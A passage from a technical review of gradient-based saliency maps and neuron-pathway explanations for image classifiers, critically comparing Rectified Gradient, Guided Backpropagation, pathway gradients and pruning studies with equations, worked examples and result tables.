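| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

Selecting by gradient alone picks unit 4, which contributes nothing because its activation is zero. Selecting by activation alone picks unit 1, which contributes 3. Selecting by the product of gradient and activation picks unit 2, the largest positive contributor. Because the model is linear, this product is exactly the effect of ablating the unit.

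But unit 3 has the largest effect. Removing it would raise the output by 100, five times the effect of removing unit 2. Kim and colleagues considered ranking by absolute size, which would pick unit 3. They decided against it because a classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so the units that raise the score explain the choice. They also tried absolute size in the lower layers and found the maps worse, again judging by eye. Their rule is reasonable for showing which units raised the score for a class, but someone who sees only unit 2 cannot predict what would happen if unit 3 changed.

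Kim and colleagues extend their argument to deeper networks by assuming that the gradient arriving at each layer still measures the output's sensitivity. That may no longer be true once the rule has blocked some units higher up. Suppose a pixel with value 2 feeds two units, each with an activation of 2, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is zero for any positive pixel value, and the true gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Rectified Gradient with τ = 0 keeps the first unit, whose activation times gradient is +2, and blocks the second, whose product is −2. The pixel then receives an attribution of 2, although removing it would not change the output.

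### How the maps did in tests

A sparse map might look better only because it is sparse, so Kim and colleagues cut the maps of competing methods at the 95th percentile, which made them about as sparse as Rectified Gradient's. The trimmed maps still had specks in the background, while Rectified Gradient's had almost none. In a large classifier, the team found that gradients on irrelevant regions were fairly small near the output but grew as the backward pass multiplied them layer after layer. At the pixels, some were too large for a final cut to remove. Thresholding in every layer stops this growth, so it can change which pixels rank highest, which trimming a finished map cannot do.

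In the random-patch experiment, Rectified Gradient put very little attribution on the patch, as did DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input. A variant of Rectified Gradient that spreads the gradient more smoothly through pooling layers put the least there, while the other methods put noticeable amounts. Rectified Gradient also put less attribution outside the outlines of objects. Both results favour the method if the goal is to find pixels relevant to the task. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness because, as already described, a network can respond to a useless patch or to the background.

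The retraining tests are more informative. Besides ROAR, the team used keep-and-retrain, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels instead of the highest. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averaged the results over three CIFAR-10 networks for each setting. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | ROAR (area under the accuracy curve) | Keep-and-retrain (area over the accuracy curve) |
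|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

The two random scores add up to 1 because removing the top or the bottom of a random order is the same thing, so the areas can be read as average accuracies. After ROAR removed Rectified Gradient's top pixels, the retrained networks averaged 53.9%, compared with 54.1% for gradient times input and 55.6% for a random order. In keep-and-retrain, the networks averaged 66.2% with Rectified Gradient, compared with 60.7% for DeepLIFT and 55.6% for a random order.

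A difference of 0.2 percentage points between averages of three networks, with no error bars, could easily be due to chance, but a difference of more than 5 points probably isn't. Redundancy is a likely reason for the contrast. If a bird's beak and wings can each identify the species on their own, a retrained network loses little accuracy when the beak is removed and keeps most of its accuracy when only the beak remains. In that case, the top pixels are nearly sufficient for identifying the species but not necessary.

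The team's trimming of the other methods' maps may also have affected the results. They applied the 95th-percentile cut in the quantitative tests too, which left 95% of each map's pixels tied at zero and erased any useful order among them. Even the lowest ROAR setting, 10%, removes every nonzero pixel plus some tied ones, while even the highest keep-and-retrain setting, 90%, removes only tied pixels. The table therefore doesn't measure how the untrimmed methods would have done. Rectified Gradient's maps were about as sparse, so it may have had the same disadvantage.

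The shape of the removed region is another possible cause. Rong and colleagues found that a network can recognise classes from masks alone. This is a particular concern for keep-and-retrain, because a compact set of kept pixels on a plain fill can outline the object. The outline could raise accuracy without making the map more faithful to the original network.

The table also suggests that much of the ROAR result has little to do with selecting units. Multiplying the plain gradient by the input improves its ROAR score by 0.0160, while replacing it with Rectified Gradient improves the score by 0.0183. In keep-and-retrain, the multiplication accounts for only about a quarter of the total gain, so the layer-by-layer thresholds appear to account for most of it.

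### A map of the network or a copy of the image

Since Rectified Gradient is a stricter version of Guided Backpropagation, it could have the same faults. The most serious is that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a small convolutional network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything.

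Their network slides N small filters wᵢ over the image, each comparing itself with one patch yⱼ at a time, and then adds up the results with output weights Vᵢⱼ. Up to a constant, the Guided Backpropagation map is

$$s(x)\propto\sum_j D_j^{\top}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(V_{ij},0)\;w_i\;\mathbf{1}\left[w_i^{\top}y_j>0\right]$$

where D with a transpose sign puts each patch back in its place. For a given patch, the sum includes only filters that responded positively, and these all point to some extent in the patch's own direction. Their other components are random and cancel out when there are many filters, which leaves a multiple of the patch. The output weights decide which class the map is supposed to explain, but after the method discards the negative ones, the rest average out to the same positive number for every class. Putting the patches back together gives approximately the original image.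 In a plain gradient map the positive and negative output weights cancel, and the result is random noise, as one would want from a network that knows nothing.

Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough for a close copy of the input image. With 256 larger filters, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random network. In a trained network the copy is only partial, because trained filters respond to some patches, such as those with edges, and not to others. This filtering depends very little on the class. In VGG-16, leaving the final layers random gave almost the same map as training them. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby (a tall fur hat), the plain gradient map changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

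Kim and colleagues replied that the proof does not cover Rectified Gradient, because its threshold is above zero and depends on a product that does not follow the distribution the proof assumes. This shows only that one proof does not apply. They also repeated the panda-style test on other images, and their maps usually did change with the predicted class. That result is evidence in the method's favor, but altering the image also changes activations throughout the network, so a map can change without depending on the final layers that choose the class.

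### Random weights and dark pixels

A more direct check is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this layer by layer, starting at the output, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, while Guided Backpropagation did not. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of their attributions became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible long afterwards because it came from multiplying by the input. The team also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Some methods still produced maps of these networks that looked plausible enough that an analyst might accept them. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

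Rectified Gradient fails this check. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran it on eight methods that change the backward pass, including Rectified Gradient at the recommended 98th percentile. Only DeepLIFT passed. For the others, randomizing the later layers barely changed the maps, although those layers decide the class. They also found a bug in the earlier team's code that had made Guided Backpropagation look insensitive to the early layers as well. With the bug fixed, its maps change when the early layers change, but it still fails on the later ones.

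For several of the eight methods the cause is that they pass back only positive values. Going back through a layer is then a multiplication by a matrix without negative entries, and a long chain of such matrices usually pushes every starting point in the same direction. A made-up case shows how fast this can happen. Take a matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and apply it four times:

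$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^4=\begin{pmatrix}41&40\\40&41\end{pmatrix}$$

After only four layers, starting from (1, 0) for one class gives (41, 40) and starting from (0, 1) for another gives (40, 41), so the two explanations are nearly identical. DeepLIFT avoids this because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. Rectified Gradient and Guided Backpropagation fail somewhat differently. They cut off gradients, which makes the backward pass nonlinear, and for them Sixt and colleagues rely on the reconstruction argument. But they too discard negative evidence to get a clean picture.

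Sixt and colleagues note that the retraining test, ROAR, did not separate Guided Backpropagation, which fails the check, from Integrated Gradients, which does not have the convergence problem. A good ROAR score is therefore not evidence that a map depends on the whole network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the check. Many test photographs contain only one object, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained networks whose labels depended on only one of them. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and gave clearly different maps for a random network. This result weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, and perhaps indirectly against Rectified Gradient, but it does not explain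 why a map should stay the same when the layers that choose the class change. Passing the check also proves little, since a method that turned a network's weights into meaningless dots would pass.

The final multiplication by the pixel values causes a separate problem. Many systems store black as zero, so black pixels always get an attribution of zero. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, put a black square on 2,000 of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier to detect the square, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. The square was the only relevant part of the images, but Rectified Gradient gave every pixel inside it an attribution of zero. On portraits, it highlighted the skin around a pair of sunglasses and left out the sunglasses. Rescaling the pixel values so that zero means mid-grey only moved the problem to grey objects, such as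 great grey owls. Leaving out the final multiplication fixed all three cases.

Smilkov and colleagues had already warned of this in 2017 with the example of a black ball on a white background. They also argued for multiplying because, in a linear model, a weight times its input is exactly that input's contribution. Both points are correct, but whether an attribution of zero is right depends on the baseline. It is right for a black baseline, because setting a black pixel to black has no effect. But the user wanted to know what would happen without the square, and black is the wrong baseline for that question. A deletion test that fills removed pixels with black would miss the error for the same reason.

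### Trimming the map or training the model

A researcher can also trim a finished gradient map or train a network whose gradients are already sparse, without changing the backward pass. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) argue for training. To show what trimming loses, they measured the average fall in the output over the removal steps, which is closely related to the deletion score. The table gives the percentage by which this average fall was smaller for each sparse method than for the denser method it is based on, after 20, 50 and 100 removal steps.

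| Sparse method | Compared with | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed gradient | Plain gradient | 2.75 | 18.93 | 36.16 |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | 25.34 | 24.84 | 18.13 |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | SmoothGrad | 11.29 | 32.32 | 45.61 |

Trimming changes the pixel ranking only by creating ties among the pixels it sets to zero, so the trimmed gradient's losses must come from those ties. The figures are consistent with this. The losses are close to zero over the first 20 steps, because the surviving pixels are still in their original order, and they grow once the test reaches the zeroed pixels. Trimming therefore removed real information about the lower-ranked pixels. Sparsified SmoothGrad, which adds a sparsifying step to SmoothGrad, loses most at the start, so ties cannot be the main cause of its losses. Sparse MoreauGrad computes its map by solving an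 optimisation problem with a penalty on density, which can reorder the pixels.

Gong and colleagues' own approach uses adversarial training, which Chalasani and colleagues had already found to produce sparse maps. The mathematics explains why. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε will push every pixel in whichever direction increases the training loss L. To first order, the damage is

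$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\delta^{\top}\nabla_xL=\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1$$

which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. With gradients of 3, −1 and 0 and an ε of 0.1, the attacker adds 0.4 to the loss. Training against the attack therefore penalises that sum, and penalties of this kind tend to drive many values to zero. Other limits on the attacker favour other patterns, such as gradients concentrated in connected patches. Adding a penalty directly to ordinary training failed to give well-structured maps.

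The team trained classifiers on Imagenette, a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet. They scored the maps with DiffROAR, which compares the accuracy of networks retrained without the top-ranked pixels to that of networks retrained without the bottom-ranked ones. A higher score means the map better separates useful pixels from useless ones.

| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
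| Ordinary | 0.465 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 0.567 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 0.620 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.10 | 0.655 | 1.97 | 78.85 |

A little adversarial training improved all three measures. With more of it, the maps kept getting sparser, but DiffROAR and accuracy fell. If sparsity itself made these maps better, the last row would have the highest score. On artificial images where the researchers knew which regions identified the class, the share of highlighted pixels that lay on those regions rose from 16% to 31% in the mildly sparse maps.

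Gong and colleagues say that their method loses no fidelity, which is true by definition because they measure fidelity by comparing each map with the plain gradient, and their map is the plain gradient. But the network is new, so its map cannot explain an existing classifier.

Their randomisation checks also offer only limited reassurance. The maps did change as the weights became random. But the network the team adversarially trained on shuffled labels gave the same answer for every image, so its gradient was zero everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues used a much harder test, training their networks to memorise over 95% of the shuffled labels.

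Sparsity can inflate scores on other measures too. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and compared their maps. Sparsified SmoothGrad scored high on structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, mainly because both maps were almost empty. They often highlighted different pixels.

### What smoother maps give up

The idea that the noise is truthful returned in a more precise form in August 2025. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe maps by their spatial frequencies. A map that changes gradually across the image has mostly low frequencies, and one that jumps from pixel to pixel has many high ones. If S(ω) is the share of a map's power at frequency ω, its expected frequency is

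$$\mathrm{EF}=\int\omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Their main theorem links the map to the network. For data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, sharp changes in the network's output as pixel values vary show up as high frequencies in the gradient map. ReLUs cause such sharp changes because they have a corner at zero. The researchers replaced them with softplus, a rounded version with an adjustable parameter β:

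$$\mathrm{softplus}(x;\beta)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

As β grows, the corner sharpens and the function approaches a ReLU. On all four datasets, with ten random starts for each, networks with sharper corners produced saliency maps with higher expected frequencies. Since the architecture and training settings were otherwise the same, the graininess of the maps is at least partly a property of the network. The theory relies on approximations that the authors say call for caution, but the experimental results are consistent with it.

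Methods that smooth a map remove those frequencies. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the result as an explanation of a surrogate, a smoother function that stands in for the network. For SmoothGrad this is literally true, because averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an input gives the gradient of the network's average output over those copies. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, summed over the data. Because most surrogates are implicit, in practice the researchers use the change in expected frequency instead.

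On a ReLU classifier trained on Imagenette, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and, by definition, no gap. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency to 0.286 with a gap of 0.104, and Guided Backpropagation lowered it to 0.300 with a gap of 0.090. Training the same kind of network with a rounded ReLU, like adversarial training, simplifies the map by changing the model. It lowered the plain gradient's frequency to 0.202, still with no gap, and SmoothGrad then changed almost nothing.

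The gap is useful for showing that smoothing has drawbacks, but it is a poor measure of faithfulness on its own. Like the Gini index, a power spectrum ignores position, so a map moved ten pixels to the left would still have a gap close to zero. Giving the plain gradient a gap of zero also assumes that the gradient is the right explanation, but whether it is depends on the size of the change one wants to predict.

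For example, suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, with 5 on the left and 4.9 on the right. The gradient is 1 for the left input and 0 for the right. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 1 gives about 0.53 and 0.47, because the noise makes the right input larger almost half the time. If the left input falls by 0.05, the output also falls by 0.05, as the gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad predicts about half that. If the left input falls by 1, the output falls by only 0.1, because the right input is now larger. The gradient predicts a fall of 1 and SmoothGrad a fall of 0.53, so both are wrong, but SmoothGrad is closer. It is also the only one that gives the right input any weight.

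## Neuron pathways chosen by pruning or by contribution

A sparse explanation can also identify the neurons that carried an image's information through the network, rather than the important pixels. Researchers call these neurons a pathway. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of choosing a pathway. Pruning looks for a few neurons that can reproduce the output on their own, while contribution-based selection keeps the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the output. They found that pruning can select neurons that did nothing when the network originally processed the image.

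### Two rules for choosing neurons

Let a be the list of all the neurons' activations on an image x, and let m be a mask with a 1 for each neuron to keep and a 0 for each neuron to delete. The pruning objective is

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x;\,m\odot a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert m\rVert_0\le\kappa$$

Here Φ(x) is the original output, Φ(x; m⊙a) is the output with the deleted neurons set to zero, and the loss measures the difference between them. The budget κ is the largest number of neurons the mask may keep. Lowering κ until the loss starts to rise gives the fewest neurons that leave the output unchanged.

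There are far too many masks to try them all, so practical methods approximate. Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, proposed distillation-guided routing, which leaves the network's weights alone and multiplies each channel by an adjustable gate λ. All gates start at 1, and 30 optimisation steps then reduce

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\,f(x;\Lambda)\big)+\gamma\sum_k\lVert\lambda_k\rVert_1$$

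The first term keeps the predicted probabilities close to the originals, and the penalty pushes gates towards zero. On VGG-16, the method kept 13.5% of the channels on average without changing the top prediction. To test necessity, Wang and colleagues switched off kept channels in the original network. Switching off the most important 1% of them, or 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy by 33.84 percentage points, and switching off all of them lowered it to nearly zero. The pathways therefore did well on both tests, but a gate can rise above 1, so some channels may have reproduced the prediction only because the method amplified them.

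Khakzar and colleagues proposed ranking neurons by contribution instead. Their simpler estimate is the size of activation times gradient:

$$c_j=\left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial\Phi(x)}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

The other estimate uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient while the activations grow from zero to their actual values:

$$c_j=a_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial\Phi(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\,d\alpha$$

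In this formula, a stands for the activations of one layer, which all increase together. The contributions in each layer then add up to the output minus the output with that layer set to zero, so the team could rank neurons from different layers in a single list. Under both formulas, a neuron with zero activation contributes zero, so it cannot enter the pathway if the cut-off is positive.

### How a silent neuron switches on

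A ReLU neuron is inactive on an image if the sum of its weighted inputs is zero or less. Often an active neuron in an earlier layer is keeping that sum down, and deleting it can raise the sum above zero and activate the inactive neuron.

In an invented network, neurons A and B form the first layer and both have an activation of 2. In the second layer, C computes B − 2A and D copies A, with negative results set to zero. The output is C + D.

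| Neurons kept | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A and D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both pairs reproduce the output exactly, so the pruning objective does not distinguish between them. But when the full network processed the image, C was inactive and the output came entirely through A and D. Activation times gradient is 2 for A and D and 0 for B and C, so contribution-based selection picks the pair the network used.

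Khakzar and colleagues wrote a greedy pruning algorithm designed to find the wrong kind of pathway. It scores every neuron by the size of its activation times gradient, deletes the neurons with the lowest nonzero scores, then reruns the network and recomputes the scores, repeating until it reaches the budget. Ordinary pruning would delete silent neurons first because their score is zero, but this algorithm keeps them. In the invented network, A and D tie for the lowest nonzero score. The algorithm deletes both, C switches on, and the output stays the same with only B and C remaining.

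### What the pathways contained

The team extracted pathways from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons each time. About 69% of the neurons selected by the greedy algorithm were originally inactive, compared with about 8% of those selected by distillation-guided routing started from ones.

The 69% proves that such pathways exist in a real network, but it doesn't show how often ordinary pruning would find them, because the algorithm is designed to keep silent neurons. The 8% is a better guide to a method people use, and it is fairly low. An earlier paper from the same team, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, reported that about half the neurons in a small CIFAR-10 classifier are silent on an average image. If VGG-16 is similar, choosing neurons at random would give a much worse result than 8%. The 8% may not apply to the original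 form of distillation-guided routing, though. Khakzar and colleagues gave each neuron its own gate, whereas Wang and colleagues gated whole channels, which are silent only if they are silent at every position.

When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1 instead of at 1, the pathways drifted much further from the originally active neurons. This is probably because gates of 1 reproduce the original network, in which a silent neuron's gate has no effect on the output, so only the penalty acts on that gate and pushes it down. Random gates change the network before the first step, so some silent neurons may already be active.

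To see what information the pathways carried, the team generated images that maximised the output when only the selected neurons could operate. For a photograph of figs, the full network produced general fig-like features, and all the originally active neurons together produced an image close to the photograph. With 98% of the neurons removed, the contribution-based pathways still reproduced the figs, but not the rest of the scene. The pruned pathways produced noise-like images, except for those found by distillation-guided routing initialised with ones.

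These pictures support contribution-based selection, but the evidence is only visual. The full set of active neurons already recovers most of the photograph, so almost any sample of them might recover part of it. A comparison with a random 2% of the active neurons would help test this. The loss of the background is more informative, because it suggests that the ranking did more than pick active neurons.

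### Freezing the other neurons instead of deleting them

To turn a pathway into a saliency map, Khakzar and colleagues froze each unselected neuron at its original value, as a constant that passes back no gradient, instead of deleting it. Inactive neurons therefore stay inactive, and every selected neuron receives the same inputs as before.

A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. If z is a neuron's sum before the ReLU, the distance an image can move before the first switch is

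$$\hat\epsilon=\min_{j}\frac{|z_j|}{\lVert\nabla_x z_j\rVert_2}$$

For example, a neuron with a sum of 0.5 and a gradient of length 10 allows a distance of 0.05. Frozen neurons cannot switch, so only the selected neurons limit this distance. Both contribution formulas select only active neurons, whose sums are positive. The distance is therefore greater than zero, and the frozen model is linear around the image. The team calls this model's gradient with respect to the pixels the "pathway gradient".

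The proof is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because it doesn't establish how large the linear region is. The unaltered network is also linear around an image, by the same formula, unless some neuron's sum is exactly zero. Freezing is useful if it makes the linear region larger, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

Freezing also changes what the explanation means. A frozen model reproduces the original output whichever neurons someone selects, even if they select none, so matching the output is no longer evidence for the pathway. In the long-tailed sum from the first section, freezing the thousand small units turns the output into the large unit plus a constant 20. This correctly predicts what happens if only the large unit changes, but a change to the image may affect the small units too. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the large unit by 1 and lowers each small unit by 0.001.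 The real output stays the same, but the frozen model predicts a rise of 1.

Deleting a neuron measures something different from its contribution score, and the two measures disagree in the four-neuron network. Deleting A from the full network doesn't change the output, because C switches on and replaces what D loses. If C is frozen at zero, deleting A lowers the output by 2, exactly matching its contribution score. The contribution scores describe the pathway the network used, but they don't predict the effect of an ordinary ablation here. Backup heads in language models cause the same problem.

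In the 2019 paper, deleting the roughly half of neurons with the smallest activation times gradient had no effect on the output. Deleting 70% changed the output of ResNet-50, another image classifier, by about 15% on average, and beyond 80% the change became large. A contribution-based pathway with only 10% or 2% of the neurons is therefore unlikely to be sufficient in the sense that the pruning objective requires, because although it avoids the silent neurons, it may no longer reproduce the output.

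Deletion can work better for a simpler task. In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) used activations and gradients to choose, for each class, 10% of the channels in the last six convolutional layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Without retraining, the reduced networks recognised 98.6% of the images in their class but also accepted 11.0% of the others. With ten equally common classes, about half the images they accepted would belong to other classes.

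### How pathway gradients scored

The team first randomized a ResNet-50's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. The pathway gradients changed, as they should. Rectified Gradient fails this check, even though it also selects units by activation times gradient. One likely reason for the difference is that pathway gradients keep negative gradients.

The degradation test removes the least important pixels first and measures how much the original network's output changes. Lower is better in every column below.

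| Method | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap | Degradation, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient (activation times gradient) | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient (integrated gradients) | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

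Pathway gradients did far better than integrated gradients applied to pixels, and about as well as Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that scoring neurons works better than scoring pixels because each neuron responds to a group of related pixels. Removing a single pixel from a fig barely changes a classifier's output, so a method that treats pixels separately can miss the importance of the whole fruit.

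The last row shows why the ROAR results need caution. Smoothing the maps with a filter that erases isolated bright specks lowered the ROAR area on CIFAR-10 by 0.050, five times the unsmoothed map's lead over Grad-CAM. On Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, it moved the method from slightly behind Grad-CAM to slightly ahead. Like blurring, smoothing adds no information about the network, so the order of the best methods in the table is not evidence about which is most faithful.

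The gap between pathway gradients and pixel-level integrated gradients is larger, at 0.167 on CIFAR-10, but smoothness might explain part of that too. Song and colleagues measured how jagged the removed regions were for a range of attribution methods. A linear fit on jaggedness alone explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Comparing pathway gradients with other methods at equal smoothness would show how much of the gap remains.

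The 2019 paper found that more pruning improved the ROAR scores only up to a point. At 95% pruning, the maps had lost useful information and scored worse.

Khakzar and colleagues take the test results as confirmation that they selected the right neurons. That evidence is indirect, because the tests change pixels or randomise weights and never intervene on the selected neurons. The degradation test provides the strongest evidence of the three because it uses the original network without retraining, but pathway gradients and Grad-CAM score almost the same on it.

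### What later work confirmed and disputed

*Synaptic Stripping* (2023) uses the switching effect deliberately, removing some of the weights that feed neurons which have stopped responding. This can make those neurons respond again. The paper focuses on fully connected layers because removing a weight from a convolutional filter affects the whole channel. This supports the mechanism, but it concerns permanent changes to a network, not explanations of single images.

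Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) agree in *NeuCEPT* that a distilled pathway may not preserve the original mechanism. They also say, incorrectly, that distillation-guided routing retrains the model, when it trains only the gates. But they dispute contribution-based selection as well. They trained one network to recognise ten digits and then retrained it to separate even from odd, expecting it to keep treating each digit differently. A second network learned only to separate even from odd. They chose ten neurons with each selection method, grouped images by those neurons' activations, and checked whether the groups matched the digits better in the first network than in the second.

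Vu and colleagues' own method, which looks for the neurons that carry the most information about the output, consistently found a difference. At some layers, four attribution methods, including integrated gradients, found almost none. However, Vu and colleagues added up the attributions over all images of a class, while Khakzar and colleagues chose neurons separately for each image. A neuron that contributes equally to every even digit matters to each decision but does not help distinguish a 2 from a 4. The experiment therefore shows that choosing neurons by high contribution is a poor way to find differences between images, but not whether it identifies the neurons behind one output.

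Another objection is that scoring neurons one at a time misses their joint effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, choose one neuron per layer, adding at each step the neuron that most increases a joint score:

$$\mathrm{JAS}=\Big(\sum_n a_n\Big)\int_0^1\sum_l\frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_l}\,d\alpha$$

F is the probability of the image's labelled class, and the sums run over the chosen neurons. Ordinary integrated gradients would multiply each activation by its own gradient, and the total would equal the change in probability. This score multiplies the summed activations by the summed gradients, so it need not equal that change. Its average on one model was 1.0086, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

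The score still found influential neurons when the team intervened on the original models. In a transformer first trained to fill in missing parts of images, setting the twelve chosen neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 26.5%. Zeroing the neurons chosen by an earlier method based on integrated gradients lowered it by 15.67%, and zeroing the most active neurons lowered it by 2.8%. In three transformers trained with labels throughout, zeroing the new method's neurons lowered accuracy by only 2.4% to 5.28%, so these models still made most of their correct predictions without them. Doubling the chosen neurons' activations raised accuracy in all four models, but this is weaker evidence because the method selects neurons for their effect on the labelled class.

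## Whether pruned image classifiers are easier to explain

People usually prune networks to save memory and computing time. Pruning produces a different model, whereas selecting a pathway leaves the classifier unchanged. If the pruned model were easier to explain, anyone who needed explanations could deploy it instead of the original. The evidence so far suggests that pruning makes the pattern of weights tidier without making the decisions simpler. Some reported gains in faithfulness may come from retraining, or from pruned models being more fragile.

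### How pruning works

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, with a cut-off set for each layer or for the whole network. It ignores the size of the inputs they multiply. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and 1, with inputs of 10 and 1, so its weighted sum is 6. Magnitude pruning deletes the weight of 0.5 and the sum falls to 1, whereas deleting the larger weight would have left 5.

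Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Wanda that takes the inputs into account. The score of the weight from input j to output i is

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where the second factor measures the typical size of input j over a small set of examples. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring share of the weights feeding each output. The score resembles activation times gradient, because a weight times its input is exactly what the neuron's sum loses when the weight goes. But it measures the loss at that neuron, not at the model's final output. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of a language model with seven billion parameters, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning.

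Researchers usually follow pruning with recovery finetuning, which trains the remaining weights further while the deleted ones stay at zero. The model can be trained on labels again or trained to match the original model's predicted probabilities, which is called distillation. Some researchers instead reset the remaining weights to their values at or near the start of training and retrain them.

The extra training after pruning can matter more than the pruning. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned and retrained GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Their best version reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, about two percentage points above the original. But the original reached 72.1% when they trained it for another 50 passes through the data without pruning.

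### Why fewer weights might help

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered the possibility that unnecessary weights obscure a simpler function. However, pruning ResNet-50 did not increase the number of units that matched a human-recognisable concept. That number held steady until pruning began to reduce accuracy.

Von Rad and Seuffert also found no significant relationship between the pruning rate and their interpretability score (correlation 0.092). A unit's score depends on how similar the images that activate it look. Networks with an accuracy of 0.1% could still score highly, so the score measures how easy the units are to interpret, not whether they help the network classify images correctly.

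In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) expect a network with fewer weights to compute a simpler function with smaller and more stable gradients, which should make its saliency maps less noisy. They also expect it to rely on fewer input features, which should make the maps sparser.

Pruning does not necessarily shrink a classifier's gradients, and smaller gradients do not necessarily make a gradient map sparser. Suppose two hidden units both copy a pixel x, and the output is three times the first minus twice the second. The output equals x, so its gradient is 1. Deleting the smaller output weight leaves 3x, which triples the gradient. Even if pruning halved every gradient, the map's pixel ranking and its Gini index, a measure of sparsity, would stay the same.

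Very small gradients can make a Grad-CAM map degenerate. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports this in medical image classifiers pruned to 95%, where magnitude and random pruning pushed most of the gradients close to zero. SNIP, which scores weights by their estimated effect on the training loss, kept the gradients larger and the maps largely consistent.

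### Sparser maps and blurrier concepts

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier, trained on Imagenette. They removed the weights smallest in magnitude across the whole network, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, retrained, and repeated this until 70% of the weights were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the unpruned network.

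The study measured sparsity with the Gini index and faithfulness with ROAD. It summarised the ROAD results as an area, which is larger when accuracy falls faster. The table shows how much pruning gave the best result on each measure.

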